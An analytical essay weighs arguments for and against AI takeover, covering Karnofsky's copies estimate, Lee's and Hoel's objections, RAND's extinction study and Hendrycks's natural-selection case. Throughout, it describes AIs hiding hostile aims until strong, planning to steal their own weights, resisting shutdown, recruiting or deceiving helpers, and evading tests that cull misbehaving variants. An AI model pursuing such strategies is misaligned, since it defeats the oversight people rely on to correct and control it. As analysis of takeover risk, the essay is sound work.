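An AI without a body could still act in the physical world by getting people to do things for it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. An AI could pay people, blackmail them, trick them or just ask. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users demanded it back that some of the company's researchers were surprised, even though the model had only flattered them. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up to a Halloween parade that did not exist. AISafety.info adds the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously without doing anything that required being human.

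People used to object that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. The book describes ingenious ways for an AI to escape a sealed computer, but Alexander thinks these hardly matter now, since companies routinely connect their AIs to the internet.

The AI wouldn't need its own industrial base at the start either. According to the supplement's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, it could use people's computers, factories and DNA laboratories until it had built something better. But this dependence gives people some leverage. The Spectator reports the book's view that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first, and comments that an AI that had to bribe or seduce people would be showing its vulnerability.

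The parade shows that getting some people to do things doesn't require superintelligence, but getting enough people to do the right things, in secret and for months, is much harder. Similarly, a crime boss can run a business from a prison cell but usually can't escape. This part of the case therefore answers the objection that software can't affect the physical world, but it shows only that a superintelligence could win, not that it would.

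### Waiting until it is strong

*The Problem* predicts that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively. It argues that lying low until there is a chance to seize power is so obvious a strategy that even fairly unintelligent humans manage it. In the betting example, a player with a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet raises the chance of winning everything from 4 per cent to about a third by quietly gathering ten chips before the first bet.

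*Can we just pull the plug?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, adds that companies are reluctant to switch off AIs that earn them money. When companies caught models planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, for instance that the model was too incompetent to succeed. By the time a company noticed a real escape, the AI might already be running on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut off a strong AI, because it runs across many machines. Companies are trying layers of defences instead, but researchers don't yet know whether these would stop a system designed to evade them.

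Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer model with different goals, and people can use the time to improve their defences. Weaker models may reveal the strategy before a stronger one can use it. *The Problem* itself notes that the first AIs to plot against their evaluators are bad at it, though MIRI expects observers to wrongly conclude that such plots are harmless.

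An AI could hide a hostile aim without being a superintelligence. Building up money, computers and allies while people watched its actions and inspected its weights would take much more ability. If it could do that, then in many cases where it could win, it probably would, because it could wait to act until the odds were good.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. His essay for the blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes an AI that can do roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer, and supposes that all its copies coordinate, for whatever reason, to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky argues that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

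The argument rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky took his estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which measures computing in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. He assumed that training the AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If its owners then used the same amount of computing to run copies, they would get:

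10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about five billion; the copies would equal about 6 per cent of it. He expects the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and could research how to run more copies on the same machines.

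Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies now needs some adjustment, because it assumed that this AI would arrive around 2036, and an earlier arrival would probably mean less hardware. With a thousandth of the training computation and the same computation to run each copy, the estimate falls to 300,000. The only recent figure for comparison is the guess in the book's supplement that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. This is 1,500 times fewer than Karnofsky's figure, though it reflects customer demand for a less capable model, not the most that the training hardware could run. The number would have to double about once a year to reach 300 million by 2036.

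Speed makes up part of the difference, because at the speeds Amodei expects, even one million copies would do as much work as 10 million to 100 million people. So Karnofsky may have overestimated the number of copies without being far wrong about the amount of labour.

He anticipates the objection that people could unplug the servers. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, property where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or use a company's own servers while pretending to work for it. Once a headquarters had enough weapons, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. He thinks keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't remove the danger either, because one escaped AI could rent or steal the idle computers and fill them with copies of itself.

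This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. Three hundred million people with nothing in common but their abilities wouldn't be a threat to civilisation, and copies that work for different owners on different tasks might not share a goal. Identical weights probably make cooperation easier, but Karnofsky only assumes cooperation for the sake of argument. He claims only that AIs acting together in those numbers could win, which is reasonable.

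### What sympathetic readers find missing

Piper agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone, and considers this their strongest argument. But she objects that their book also relies on two premises it barely argues for. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly without also giving it long-term goals of its own. The other is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about the first premise, because people mostly imagine building a much better version of ChatGPT, not a hostile machine that they would then outwit.

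She also acknowledges that the online notes usually supply the steps the book leaves out. *The Problem* argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because the world is full of surprises and a system has to keep returning to its target after each setback. This argument is persuasive for an AI that runs a business for a year, but less so for one that answers difficult questions one at a time. The supplement's *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in the dark and fog. Primate brains crossed a critical threshold that an outside observer would not have noticed, and AI might cross one too.

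Alexander observes that the book spends most of its effort on showing that an AI would end up with the wrong goals, and he wonders whether that is the step most people doubt. A sceptic could instead ask how long an AI would take to overcome humans' "legacy advantage", meaning everything people have because they were here first. Alexander still finds it hard to choose reasonable numbers that put the chance of the full nightmare in the next decade below 5 to 10 per cent. But his own estimate of the chance of doom is below 25 per cent, while MIRI's is 90.

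One commenter on *The Problem* objected that its conclusions depend on AI advancing very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and raised the possibility that people would first have three years to work with near-human AIs. They could use those AIs to find and fix the weaknesses that a superintelligence would exploit. But if Karnofsky is right, AIs of human ability could already be dangerous in those years, and their numbers would be growing.

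## The case that intelligence is not enough for power

Karnofsky and MIRI both reason from what AIs could work out to what they could make happen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this inference is mistaken. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability, or how well a system does its tasks, from power, or the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than hunter-gatherers did, with much the same brains, because they have better tools. Likewise, a model that becomes more capable gains no money, machinery or legal authority until someone gives it those things or it takes them.

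Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting organisations to use the product. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect use to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators slow it down. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between more capable AI and its effects on society. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish writes that people who worry about superintelligence assume a more capable model is inevitably more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, so they look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation.

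The distinction between capability and power is sound, but some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power. An AI that was good at breaking into computers wouldn't need a regulator's approval to do it. Slow adoption may not last either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore shows that a capable AI wouldn't automatically become powerful, but doesn't rule out that it could.

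### A bad starting position

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, a 2021 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. He says he wouldn't worry even if someone built a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on. He argues that even a casual player could beat it at chess if it had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, Hoel thinks great human players would consistently win if the machine started 30 seconds late. Even if it thought 100 times faster, its game wouldn't run any faster. He compares conquering the world to a StarCraft match in which the AI starts with one drone and humans have bases all over the map.

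Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a master's degree in computer science, gives two examples of why intelligence is not enough for power in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023). A modern weapons expert sent back 100,000 years would be unlikely to dominate a tribe of Neanderthals, because he would starve or be killed before he could make a gun. And when the physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that a fission bomb was possible, he couldn't build one in his garage. Building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman then decided how to use it. An AI with an idea for a weapon would likewise need a great deal of help, and the helpers might keep the weapon.

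These examples all concern a lone newcomer that its opponents can recognise. The AI that MIRI and Karnofsky describe would have many copies and, unlike a StarCraft drone, would work for its opponents while it gathered strength. One of The Intrinsic Perspective's readers thought it more likely that people would let AIs make more and more decisions until nobody could manage without them. The AI would then already hold positions of influence throughout society.

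Another reader noticed that Hoel's claim that there is no way to "consistently" conquer the world depends heavily on the word "consistently". A strategy that fails nine times in ten isn't consistent, but it could still succeed. Hoel clearly means that a lone AI could never win, but his examples show only that it couldn't win from a bad enough starting position.

### What nobody can forecast

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that future AIs will far outperform people in many fields. But they argue that extra intelligence helps less and less as plans get longer, because the world is too chaotic to forecast far ahead.

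In a chaotic system, small errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every two days. A forecaster who measured the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would gain about ten doublings, or 20 days of useful forecasts. A millionfold improvement would gain only 40. In general, a forecast stays useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*)

where *d* is the doubling time, *e* is the error at the start, and *E* is the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Intelligence can help to find the right equations and build better instruments. After that, a genius and a competent forecaster face the same limit, and beyond it neither can do better than a simple rule of thumb.

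Barak and Edelman think that companies and countries behave in roughly this way, because so many unpredictable people interact in them. They cite cognitive tests that Swedish men took for the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, and members of parliament 0.7. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. However, the same data show that executives' scores rise with firm size, from about 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees. Ability seems to matter, then, and differences among people are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

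Barak and Edelman also argue that people fighting a hostile AI would have help from what they call short-term AIs, which do work that someone can judge on its own merits, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AIs and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. If the all-AI firm is better only at long-range strategy, where intelligence helps least, its advantage may be small. For the same reason, they doubt that a hostile AI with long-term plans would have an insurmountable lead over people helped by short-term AIs.

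This argument depends on the AI helpers staying loyal. On the Alignment Forum, a commenter on *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* objected that an AI might acquire a long-term goal during training and then perform well in order to keep it, so people might mistake it for a short-term tool.

A planner also may not need a long forecast. As one of Hoel's readers pointed out, next week's weather doesn't matter to a plan that works in any weather. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't say which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and correcting. An AI could similarly gather money, computers and allies, adjusting its plans as things change, and decide later how to use them.

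Chaos is therefore a good objection to an intricate plan fixed years in advance, but a weaker one to a plan that the AI keeps revising. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy with a large advantage, while a sceptic who says it can't win has to rule out all of them. Barak and Edelman don't claim to have done that, only that their conclusions are more likely to be true than false.

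### Twenty steps

Even a planner that adjusts as it goes has to get many things right. Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might require setting up many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and a single failure ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all succeed is

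0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36 per cent. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the plan has only a 12 per cent chance. To be 95 per cent sure of the whole plan, the AI would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each step.

But if the AI can make a second, independent attempt at each step, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time. It then completes all 20 steps about 95 per cent of the time. Finding another route round a failed step has the same effect, if the new route is just as reliable.

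A failed attempt may alert people, though. If half of all first failures expose the plan and end it, the chance of completing all 20 steps falls to about 59 per cent. A second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If the AI has misunderstood how banks detect fraud, for instance, trying another bank may not help.

Links between the steps can also raise the AI's chance of success. The same planner takes every step, so if it is very good at one, it is probably good at the others. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is good enough never to fail, and an even chance that it succeeds at each step only 90 per cent of the time. The average for a single step is still 95 per cent, but the chance of completing all 20 is now 56 per cent.

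This arithmetic is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain that a long plan would work. It can't show that the plan would fail, because nobody knows how many steps a takeover needs or how reliable each would be. The same arithmetic applies to the people trying to stop the AI, who have to notice the plan, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, they will manage all four only about 66 per cent of the time.

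### Experiments, factories and repair crews

Some steps also take a long time. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, Lee recalls that Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament. At one test a day, that would take more than four years. Running 100 tests at a time would take 16 days, but only if no test depends on another's result. Engineers often discover the next fault only after fixing the last one. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin no longer doubts that the industry will eventually build minds as intelligent as people, but still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

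When Lee put this problem to Bostrom, Bostrom gave an answer similar to one from Yudkowsky and Soares: a smarter designer could choose a molecular structure that works without exact measurements, much as Lego bricks click together. Engineers do something similar when they make a bridge much stronger than it needs to be. But nobody knows whether such a design exists for the self-copying nanotechnology Bostrom has in mind, or whether an AI could recognise one without testing it. The need for experiments makes a takeover within days much less likely. An AI could still take the time to run them, but it would risk discovery for longer.

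Lee adds that much of the knowledge an AI would need isn't public. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners would fail because economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and Lee thinks an AI would have the same trouble. Arms manufacturers, for example, are unlikely to teach a rogue AI how to make weapons. But they might teach one they believed was working for them, and companies that want useful work from an AI have a reason to show it their private data.

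The AI would then have to build things. In the comments at Understanding AI, Lee explained why Karnofsky's essay hadn't persuaded him. Suppose an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. To build a large factory for killer robots, it will need a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The people working there will realise what they are making, and some will report it. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment.

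He doubts that an AI could solve these problems by persuading people to help. They would have to help for months or years without telling their friends and families, and he finds it hard to imagine anyone being that loyal to something they could never meet. (Experiments can measure how persuasive AIs are, but it is harder to test whether an AI could get people to keep a secret for years.) His readers replied that the helpers needn't be loyal, or even know what their work was for. Staff in an automated warehouse, for example, pack whatever the system tells them to.

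Lee's objection is strong if the AI tries to raise a private army from nothing, but weaker if it already runs factories for a government or an arms company and so has the permits and the workforce. Lee more or less accepts this. When a reader described a science-fiction takeover by AIs that people had put to work in their own wars and businesses, Lee agreed that putting AI in charge of everything could end badly. He would prevent it by keeping AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure.

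Hacking might give an AI control of machinery that people had not given it. Lee asked Matthew Middelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert, for the most important attacks on physical systems in the previous 15 years. He named a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and a 2021 attack that shut an American fuel pipeline for a few days. The attack on Ukraine cut off electricity to about 200,000 people, but utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers.

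Lee concluded that attacks like these would still be only a nuisance if they became 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. This seems too optimistic, since three attacks in 15 years would become 20 a year. But he is right that such attacks wouldn't give the attacker control while people could still work the equipment by hand. A simultaneous attack on many systems would be more dangerous, because there might not be enough repair crews.

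An AI also needs people to keep it running. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, Lee writes, the internet would quickly stop working, along with any AI that depended on it. Chips wear out, and a single plant for making advanced ones costs billions of dollars. In 2023, Lee thought that few if any robots could mend power lines or replace failing servers, and that robots would need people to repair them too. While that is true, an AI that killed the people who maintain it would soon stop running. This is the only objection here that rules out a kind of success altogether, and only until machines can do the work.

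Lee expected that to take decades. RAND, an American research organisation, has since warned that a software update could one day put millions of robots under an AI's control. Robots sold for ordinary jobs could therefore provide the workforce that Lee thinks an AI would struggle to recruit.

A ruler can also need people without obeying them. Dictators depend on farmers and power-station workers, yet many have ruled for decades. Striking gives workers some leverage, but only if enough of them act together and the ruler can't punish or replace them.

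### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill every human being, a harder task than takeover. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, set aside whether an AI would try. They hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then looked for a counterexample by examining how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change.

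They found no plausible way to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout wouldn't cover all the usable farmland. Most people might die, but some would probably survive.

Pathogens were more worrying. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000. A few thousand would be enough to revive the species eventually. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team couldn't tell whether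 this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. A few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, though carbon dioxide itself would not. People already make more than that amount of plastic every year. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" but notes that it is unclear how an AI would help cause it.

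Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but isn't out of the question. The AI would have to:

- have extinction as its objective
- control the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep working after the people who maintained it had gone.

An AI that lacked even one of these would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps without meaning to. So the team, which began as sceptics, concluded that an AI could succeed, but that success was neither certain nor easy.

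The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to the three methods RAND studied. It also objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could take its time deciding what to do with the survivors.

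Rotterdam is an imperfect precedent. The German army had already invaded, so the Dutch knew what would follow if they fought on, and the occupation ended after five years, whereas a takeover has to be irreversible. But the Observatory is right that gaining control can take far fewer deaths than extinction. It also requires less of the AI, which could rely on people to run the power stations and wouldn't need to hunt down isolated communities that posed no threat to its rule. It would still need to control enough physical systems to make people obey, and to gain that control before they realised what it was doing or while they couldn't stop it.

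## The case that selection favours machines that seek power

Natural selection could fill the world with power-seeking AIs even if none of them planned to take over. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers build AIs that care about people.

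Here, as in biology, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps an organism spread at the expense of others, whether or not the organism intends anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke does not intend to harm the ant. The behaviour spread because flukes that steered ants this way left more descendants.

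### How AIs meet Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks thinks AIs will easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because an army and an advertising agency want different things from an AI. They will inherit traits, because developers copy, modify or imitate earlier models, and reuse old designs and data even when they train a new model from scratch. And they will spread at different rates, because people adopt some AIs more than others.

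This is a loose kind of inheritance, but Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, the central equation for how traits evolve, doesn't mention genes. Let *z* be how strongly an AI seeks power, and *w* the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of *z* changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The bars mark averages, and E means the average over all the AIs. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when AIs that seek more power leave more successors. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in power-seeking between an AI and its successors.

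Suppose half of all AIs score 1 for power-seeking and leave three successors each, while the other half score 0 and leave one. Selection alone then raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.75. But if developers retrain the power-seekers' successors to score a third lower, the average stays at 0.5. AIs can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without natural selection dominating their development. It dominates only if it changes AIs more than their designers do. Hendrycks thinks this will become more likely once AIs develop their own successors.

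### Firms and armies

The selection pressure comes from competition between companies. In one of Hendrycks's scenarios, a company starts by giving its AI a detailed description of every advertisement it wants. After a successful year, the managers just ask for a new campaign. Later they give the AI a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that agree.

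Users also decide what their AIs may do. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it, so the second will sometimes earn more. How often this happens depends on enforcement. If breaking a rule earns 10 and the fine is 100, breaking it pays only when the chance of a fine is below 10 per cent. Courts and regulators can therefore change which AIs selection favours, though only for offences they can detect.

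Armies face a harsher choice. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their AIs if they give them more autonomy, but who would certainly lose the war if only the enemy took that step. Many would take the risk. If ten countries did, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 65 per cent.

Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he compares Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, with later systems that teach themselves and that even their makers don't fully understand. The comparison shows that developers will give up understanding to get better performance, but not that the newer systems seek more power.

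Hendrycks expects certain traits to help almost any AI spread, much as eyes helped many separate lineages of animals. Being useful is one such trait, but merely seeming useful can also work. An AI that is deeply integrated into a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it lasts longer. An AI that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it. Selection also favours honest usefulness, so the result depends on how often the harmful traits help an AI spread more than honest usefulness does.

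### Why kinship and favours would not protect people

Natural selection has also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and sterile ants that spend their lives serving a colony. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such altruism would not extend to relations between humans and AIs.

One of them is kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for kin selection, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

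*r* × *B* > *C*

where *r* is how closely the two are related, *B* is the benefit to the relative and *C* is the cost to the helper. With *r* at 1/2, as for full siblings, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI and a human, *r* is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks words the inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Exact copies of an AI would have an *r* of 1, so selection on copying would favour one that sacrificed itself to save two others. This gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption that copies would cooperate.

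Reciprocity is another mechanism, but it makes sense only with someone who can return the help. Hendrycks thinks AIs far more capable than people would gain little from exchanging favours with them, just as people seldom trade favours with ravens. For now, AIs need people to keep them running, so reciprocity could protect people until that changes. Natural selection can also favour groups whose members cooperate, but a group of AIs would do better with humans in it only if the humans contributed something. Animals that cooperate within a group can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to other troops.

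Hendrycks also doubts that AIs will become kinder as they become wiser. For that to happen, reason would have to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and AIs would have to choose to obey them. Even if each condition independently had a 70 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all three being met would be only about one in three.

These arguments give good reason to doubt that natural selection would make AIs kind to people, but less reason to think it would make them hostile, since an AI with no kinship to humans may have no tendency either way.

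### A one-in-a-million variant

A selfish variant doesn't have to leave twice as many copies as its rivals to become common. If its share of the population is *p*, and its growth advantage per generation is *s*, then after *t* generations

*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀) × e^(*st*)

The variant makes up half the population when the left side reaches 1, which takes

*t* = ln((1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀) / *s*

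generations. A variant that starts as one in a million and has an advantage of 0.1 gets there in 13.8 ÷ 0.1, or about 138 generations. For the first 92, it makes up less than 1 per cent of the population, so anyone who checked a few dozen AIs would probably miss it. After another 92, it makes up about 99 per cent. Starting at one in a billion would delay the halfway point only to generation 207.

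Hendrycks stresses that evolution's pace depends on generations, not years. If a generation means a new commercial model every six months, 138 generations take 69 years. If it means an agent copying itself once a day, 138 generations take less than five months.

The calculation assumes that every copy of the variant inherits the trait. If 5 per cent of the copies lost it in each generation, and no other AIs gained it, the variant would level off at about 47 per cent. If 10 per cent lost it, the variant would die out. The calculation also assumes a large population. In a population of only a million, the variant would begin as a single copy, which could easily disappear by chance.

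The advantage also has to stay constant. An AI that gains by cheating trusting partners will do worse as cheats become more common and trusting partners rarer. Hendrycks himself notes that stable populations in nature often contain a mix of strategies, some of them deceptive.

Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody deletes copies of the variant. With an advantage of 0.1, deleting 10 per cent of them in each generation would make its numbers shrink. People would have to catch only a tenth of the dangerous AIs each generation, but they would have to keep doing so even if some learned to hide.

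### Who does the selecting

Whether such culling would last is a central concern of *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, a warning that two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection, and they think it may emerge soon. Under controlled selection, which they call the "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and decide which variants reproduce. Under uncontrolled selection, their "ecosystem" scenario, the variants that do best in an open environment spread.

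Developers already use controlled selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a new version, and runs tests, which people still choose, to see whether the new version is better.

The best-known example of uncontrolled selection is Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago. In it, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody defined what counted as success. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that skipped the computationally demanding steps of copying and used nearby programs instead. Their hosts evolved resistance, and then parasites of the parasites appeared. Cooperative programs also evolved, until cheats invaded them. Tierra is good evidence that selection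 can produce selfish behaviour in software with no understanding.

Müller and colleagues consider controlled selection less dangerous, but they doubt that it would stay controlled. Breeding cows for milk doesn't help a cow outwit the farmer, whereas breeding AIs for intelligence narrows the gap that lets people control them. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that intelligence may give an AI the means to escape without giving it a reason to. Breeders also have to judge a complex AI by its behaviour, and *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that this makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an AI fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests will miss the problem about nine times in ten, but with a million uses a day the failure would happen about ten times a day.

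The boundary between the two kinds of selection is also unclear in practice. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, welcome the distinction but argue that regulators need a way to measure when an AI system has become evolvable enough to require controls.

### Control that is almost good enough

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, warns more generally that imperfect human control over AIs' reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help AIs escape that control.

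Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous AIs, of which 990 misbehave openly and 10 hide it. Each round of testing removes 90 per cent of the open ones and none of the hidden ones. After three rounds, one open AI and all ten hidden ones remain. Testing has removed about 99 per cent of the dangerous AIs, but it can't detect ten of the eleven that are left. If the hidden AIs have a growth advantage of 0.1 and the harmless population stays the same size, the hidden ones would number 1,000 after about 46 generations.

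Bacteria have done something similar. In the mid-1940s, doctors could easily cure most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections. Since then, according to the National Academies, antibiotics have driven bacteria to evolve defences against all but the newest drugs.

However, an antibiotic also kills harmless bacteria, which leaves more food and space for the resistant ones, whereas testers who delete only dangerous AIs leave the harmless ones in place to compete with any dangerous ones they miss. Imperfect control can also succeed if no variant that can escape it appears in time. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because the virus ran out of people to infect before it evolved a way round the vaccine.

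An AI might acquire a trait it needs to survive sooner than a virus would. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model could work out what it needs to survive, then find and add code that provides it. Bacteria do something comparable when they take resistance genes from unrelated lineages, but they can't search for the gene they need.

Müller and colleagues therefore want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. *Robot Evolution* contains a similar proposal for robots, in which only one or a few centres could build new ones and each centre could have a kill switch. Such control is easier to enforce for robots, which need a factory to reproduce, than for software, which needs only a computer.

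### Harm without intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that the debate pays too much attention to human-level intelligence, because simple organisms can manipulate much cleverer ones. Their example is the rabies virus, which has only five major proteins but changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Inside Science reports that a fragment of one protein was enough to make mice run frantically around their cages. An AI might likewise exploit people's desire for affection and attention without being very intelligent overall.

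Rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, according to *Biological barriers underlying the extremely high fatality of symptomatic rabies*, so something without a brain can do great harm. But the virus doesn't govern anyone, and timely vaccination can prevent the disease. It also evolved its ways of exploiting mammals over a long history of infecting them. An AI would need a similar history with people or some other way to learn how to exploit them, though its training on human writing might provide one.

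Cyanobacteria did far more damage. Their photosynthesis transformed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life, without any intent to harm. This is a better precedent for an irreversible disaster, but it is still not a precedent for takeover, because cyanobacteria never controlled what other organisms did.

### A major transition

Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the term "major transitions in evolution" in 1995. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) explains that in many of these transitions, organisms that could once reproduce alone became able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, the complex cells of plants and animals probably came from a union of two simpler microbes. Critics objected that the original eight transitions had too little in common, and biologists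 have since moved towards defining a major transition as the emergence of a new kind of individual.

Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could bring another transition, in which it would "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement alone wouldn't meet the newer definition, because one species can drive out another without any new kind of individual emerging. A merger would fit better. In 2025 the biologists Rainey and Hochberg proposed that humans and AIs might become a single evolutionary individual, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. Earlier transitions didn't necessarily put the new individuals in charge, since bacteria still thrive long after animals appeared.

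Müller and colleagues don't say that the transition has happened. As The Brighter Side of News reports, they accept that people still maintain AI systems and limit how freely those systems can evolve.

### Spreading and ruling

A variant can outnumber people without governing them, as bacteria do. The traits that help it spread may also have nothing to do with power. Chickens, for example, are numerous because people like to eat them. Hendrycks himself gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome replaced Internet Explorer on many computers because it worked better, and it has no desire to dominate anyone. *Instrumental succession* makes a related objection, that much speculation about AI takeover wrongly expects advanced AIs to behave like living things.

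A program can copy itself at others' expense without ruling them. Tierra's parasites exploited other programs but never gained control over Tierra's creator, Tom Ray. Computer viruses have spread for decades, and Boudry notes that their arms race with defenders has not produced a true catastrophe.

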